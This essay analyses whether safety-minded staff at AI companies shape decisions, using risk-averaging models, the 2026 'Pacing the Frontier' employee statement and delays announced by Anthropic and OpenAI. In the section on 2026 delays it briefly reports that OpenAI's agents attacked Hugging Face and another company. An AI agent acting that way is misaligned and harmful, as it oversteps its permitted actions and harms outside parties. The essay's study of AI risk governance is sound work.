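In the example with 200 candidates, the 125 who entered put the risk at 6.4 percent on average. Suppose they all work for one company, which then hires 20 safety specialists from outside the original group. The specialists average 35 percent, and each of them puts the risk above 10 percent. The average for all 145 is

(125 × 6.4% + 20 × 35%) / 145 = 10.3%

The median stays at 5 percent, because 100 of the 145 still put the risk at 1 or 5 percent. The company would have to hire 75 specialists to move the median, and 99 to raise the average to 19 percent, the average among the original candidates.

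Neither figure shows what the company will do. If it has a rule against training any model with more than a 10 percent risk, for example, its decision depends on whose risk estimates it uses.

| Who decides | Result | Does training go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the original 125 | 6.4% | Yes |
| Average of all 145 | 10.3% | No |
| Majority vote of all 145 | 100 to 45 in favor | Yes |
| Average of ten leaders, all typical of the original 125 | 6.4% | Yes |
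| Average of ten leaders, including two typical specialists | 12.1% | No |
| Any specialist, through a veto | Above 10% | No |

If only the ten leaders' estimates count, two specialists among them raise the average p(doom) by more than 20 specialists do when everyone's estimate counts equally. If the leaders all come from the original group, the 20 specialists can affect decisions only by persuading them. Companies don't literally average p(doom) estimates, but someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to train, and a survey of the whole staff would not show whether that person is a safety specialist.

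Vetoes are the most powerful of these arrangements, but they could make the company too cautious. If any one of the 20 could stop a project, the most pessimistic of them would decide, and the company might abandon projects that most well-informed people would consider safe.

### Which safety specialists join

Some decision-makers at Anthropic say they entered the field because of the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that he started working on AI in 2014 for its medical promise, soon came to see serious dangers, and then had to decide "whether to work in the field at all." He concluded that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He thinks the chance of disaster is not fixed and that the right choices can make the risks "very small."

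That belief gives a worried person a reason to join. Someone who is just as worried but thinks nobody could make superintelligence safe in the time available has much less reason to join. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress from outside the companies, is closer to the second view. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

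The employee's model can include this kind of hope. Earlier, the reason to do safety work grew in proportion to a researcher's risk estimate, because everyone expected to remove the same share of the risk. But people who think catastrophe is nearly certain often think so because they expect safety research to fail. Suppose the share of the risk that a researcher expects to remove is proportional to the chance that things go well, 1 − p. The expected reduction in risk is then

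k × p × (1 − p)

where k is the same for everyone. It is greatest for someone who puts the risk at 50 percent. Someone at 95 percent has only about a fifth as much reason to join, the same as someone at 5 percent. The specialists who join would therefore come mainly from the middle of the range, and the most pessimistic would stay outside.

The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave estimates from 5 to 95 percent, a range wide enough to allow plenty of this kind of selection. The small 2021 survey of safety researchers is also consistent with it, since respondents at OpenAI gave much lower estimates than those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

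Specialists who join may also tolerate more risk than those who don't, or at least be more willing to work on a project they consider dangerous. Some people would refuse to help build superintelligence even if they thought their presence would make it slightly safer. A company's safety staff can therefore be its most worried employees and still be among the more optimistic or risk-tolerant people in their field. Outsiders who rely on them for a warning may get it later than they would from the rest of the field.

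### What 1,386 employees signed

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

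The signers wanted a slowdown to be possible if it became necessary, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they "don't want a pause" but are concerned about how the technology is advancing.

By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed. The table uses a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total later reached 1,386.

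| Employer | Signers on July 28 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The signers include some of the most senior people in the industry. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Google DeepMind's signers include Shane Legg, its co-founder, and Anca Dragan, who leads its safety and alignment work. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and Meta AI's chief scientist also signed.

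Many of the others don't work on safety. Their job titles include pretraining systems lead, head of Claude Code, network engineer, recruiter and account executive. Jacob Coxon, who trained models and later resigned in protest, was among them. Concern about the pace of AI therefore extends well beyond safety staff.

The signatures can't show how common that concern is, because the signers chose to sign. Anthropic employees supplied nearly half of the first day's names, which could mean that the company employs more worried people. But *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive had signed and that the company declared, "We support this petition." An Anthropic employee therefore risked little by signing and may have felt some pressure to do so. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers across all companies withheld their names, so some evidently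 expected repercussions.

People who didn't sign are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's first-day signers equaled roughly 7 percent of its early-2026 staff. The rest might have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the statement. The list had over 1,100 names the day it came out, so the organizers had probably gathered many of them beforehand through colleagues and friends. That favors people whose colleagues and friends are worried.

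Signing also reveals little about anyone's risk estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent might sign because they want the option to slow down, while someone who puts it at 50 percent might refuse because they think the request is too weak.

### Delays and proposals in 2026

OpenAI had already slowed down once before the statement appeared. A week earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and at least one other company. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

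In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the pace of AI, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No security incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

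Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off advancing its models and onto alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to the TechCrunch report reprinted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

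Anthropic's other new commitment concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a small first step toward the legal speed limit Amodei wants, which he suggests should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

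OpenAI's leaders also made proposals that month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki suggested limits for the whole industry. He proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the shared metric. A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the companies agree on how smart superintelligence may become and require safeguards before each further step, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

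Google DeepMind has contributed mainly signatures and statements. In a comment on the July statement, a Google researcher listed DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, among the leaders who publicly support being able to slow down. DeepMind appears not to have announced a delay of its own.

Even with an agreed limit, selection could again have an effect when someone has to judge whether safeguards are adequate. If the companies judge this themselves, the decision will be made by people who joined partly because they trust their employer. Outside evaluators reduce that problem, unless the company chooses them for views it likes. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but thinks disputed judgments are probably unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

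### How much time the steps would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

The table compares this with other steps. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates sharply.

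| Step | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
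| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Waiting has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The estimate for a cap on computing power comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also written for the AI Futures Project.

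These figures are estimates, and nearly all come from one group's model of a process that hasn't happened yet, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The group also favors a pause and had argued for a compute cap before Anthropic announced its delay. But the estimates include a result that favors Anthropic, since Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" if the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

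In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to improve alignment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's proposal to mean slowing to 50, but after reading about Anthropic's 14-day wait he thought 85 was more accurate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, a small fraction of the extra year or two, even if all research stopped during each one.

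Anthropic can fairly reply that the six-week delay could reduce the risk even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days, because its engineers could use the time to stop a foreign government from stealing the next model. Nobody has estimated that benefit.

### Did worried staff cause the delays?

Other causes can explain much of what happened. Altman attributed OpenAI's pause to the security breach. In his September essay, Amodei said he wanted to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He didn't mention pressure from employees. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by the time Amodei announced the November delay, Anthropic also faced growing criticism from the AI safety community outside the company.

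Still, there is some evidence that employees had influence. Before Amodei's September essay, Anthropic wrote that many employees and some senior leaders had signed the July statement, and it promised to say more about how it would contribute (Fortune, 2026). The signatures at least created a public expectation for the company to meet.

Anthropic also seems to have needed less of a shock than OpenAI to slow down. It suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June, before the breach, and no incident prompted its November delay. OpenAI paused after its own agents attacked other companies. If safety-motivated people affect decisions, the company that has recruited more of them should be quicker to slow down. But this comparison covers only two companies, which differ in many other ways.

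Even if Anthropic's decisions reflect its safety-motivated people, the founders may be the ones who matter, and people who join in ordinary safety jobs may have added little influence. Amodei had been worried about AI for years and could order a delay himself. This fits the example above, in which two specialists could stop a model as leaders but could not have stopped it from elsewhere in the company.

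Ordinary employees might matter more after a company has made a promise. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing," since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and been due to spend the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, someone would blow the whistle. This is plausible, but it requires an employee who knows the training schedule and is willing to risk their career. Evaluators with access to the company's plans could check the same thing at less personal risk.

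Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Voluntary delays depend on who is in charge, so they may end if safety-motivated leaders leave or change their minds.

### What they contribute

Defenders of joining argue first that safety researchers inside a company can study the strongest models before anyone else and find problems in time to fix them. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight." Competitors can also use any methods these researchers publish.

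Critics answer that such work also improves the product. Training with human feedback made models both easier to control and more useful. Better safeguards can also let a company sell a model to banks and hospitals that would otherwise refuse it, and the revenue can pay for the next model. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of work. Protecting model weights doesn't make a model more capable, although it protects a valuable asset. When Anthropic moves 100 people from pretraining to security, rather than hiring 100 new safety researchers, it also takes people away from making models more capable.

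The people a company draws in can be counted, but no one can measure how much they reduce the probability of catastrophe or how much their work speeds up AI. Anyone who claims to know whether the benefit outweighs the harm is guessing, including the researchers who took the jobs because they expected it would.

In Amodei's other argument, safety-motivated people affect the industry by choosing one employer over another. He hopes for a "Race to the Top," in which responsible practices attract talented people and competitors copy those practices to keep up. When a recruit says they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

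This testimony comes from someone with an interest in the strategy, and he doesn't say how many practices spread. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice so that Anthropic will consider them a good cultural fit. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. That might not matter at first, because a useful safeguard works even if a company adopted it for a mistaken reason, but the company could drop it after discovering the mistake.

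Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that a company that races to superintelligence while trying to lead on safety encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff if the company's safety practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires, as he believes they do. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company accelerates the field, but writes that it can also do more to raise other companies' standards. He believes Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall. Researchers could test whether Anthropic raises its competitors' standards by recording when each company adopted a safeguard and whether its recruiters had been losing candidates because it lacked one. Anthropic's effect on the speed of the field is harder to test, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without the company.

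Support for regulation is the third contribution. The July statement was news because the people asking for help worked at the companies concerned. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms, including regulatory capture, virtue signaling and that the industry could in theory stop the work itself. The signers answered the last criticism in the statement, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." That explains the companies' behavior but doesn't excuse it, since each company helps create the pressure on the others.

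The charge of regulatory capture fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Large companies can afford mandatory audits more easily than small ones can. But he also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' legal liability for harm, neither of which would obviously help a large company protect its position. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's June call for a way to slow AI was genuine and said Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead." The six-week November delay is evidence against that claim taken literally, but the company may still be moving very fast.

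### The price of credibility

The hardest criticism to assess is that worried staff make a dangerous project look responsible. Legislators may be less inclined to intervene if respected safety researchers work at the company. A talented engineer with doubts may join because people they admire already work there. Employees may find the race easier to accept if they can tell themselves that a good team is handling the danger.

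This could outweigh a lot of useful research. Suppose a safety team lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, while a strict law would lower it by 10. If the team's presence makes the law more than 20 percentage points less likely to pass, the team does more harm than good. Nobody knows whether the effect on legislation is close to that large, or even whether it is negative.

The effect of safety-motivated employees might be positive because their credibility also makes warnings more persuasive. Coxon's resignation and the July statement attracted attention because they came from insiders. If everyone who feared AI had stayed away, the companies might now employ almost nobody who would sign such a statement, and politicians could more easily dismiss the danger as something only outsiders believe in. But employees only have this effect if they are willing to criticize their employer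 in public. A safety researcher who reassures people for ten years and never warns them only gives the company the credibility that critics object to.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its six-week delay. Investors may have been responding to something else that day, but they evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. If caution costs companies little money, safety-motivated staff should be able to obtain more of it, and other companies have less excuse for refusing. But a delay that costs little is weak evidence that those staff could win an argument when a great deal of money was at stake.

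A better test would be for the outside evaluators at Anthropic to record each time safety staff advised against a training run or a release, what the company stood to lose by following the advice, and what the leaders did. If the leaders usually followed the advice even when that meant losing revenue or falling behind competitors, safety-motivated entrants would be changing the company's decisions. If they followed it only when they had little to lose by waiting, the 20 specialists in the example would be raising the average estimate but having little effect on decisions.
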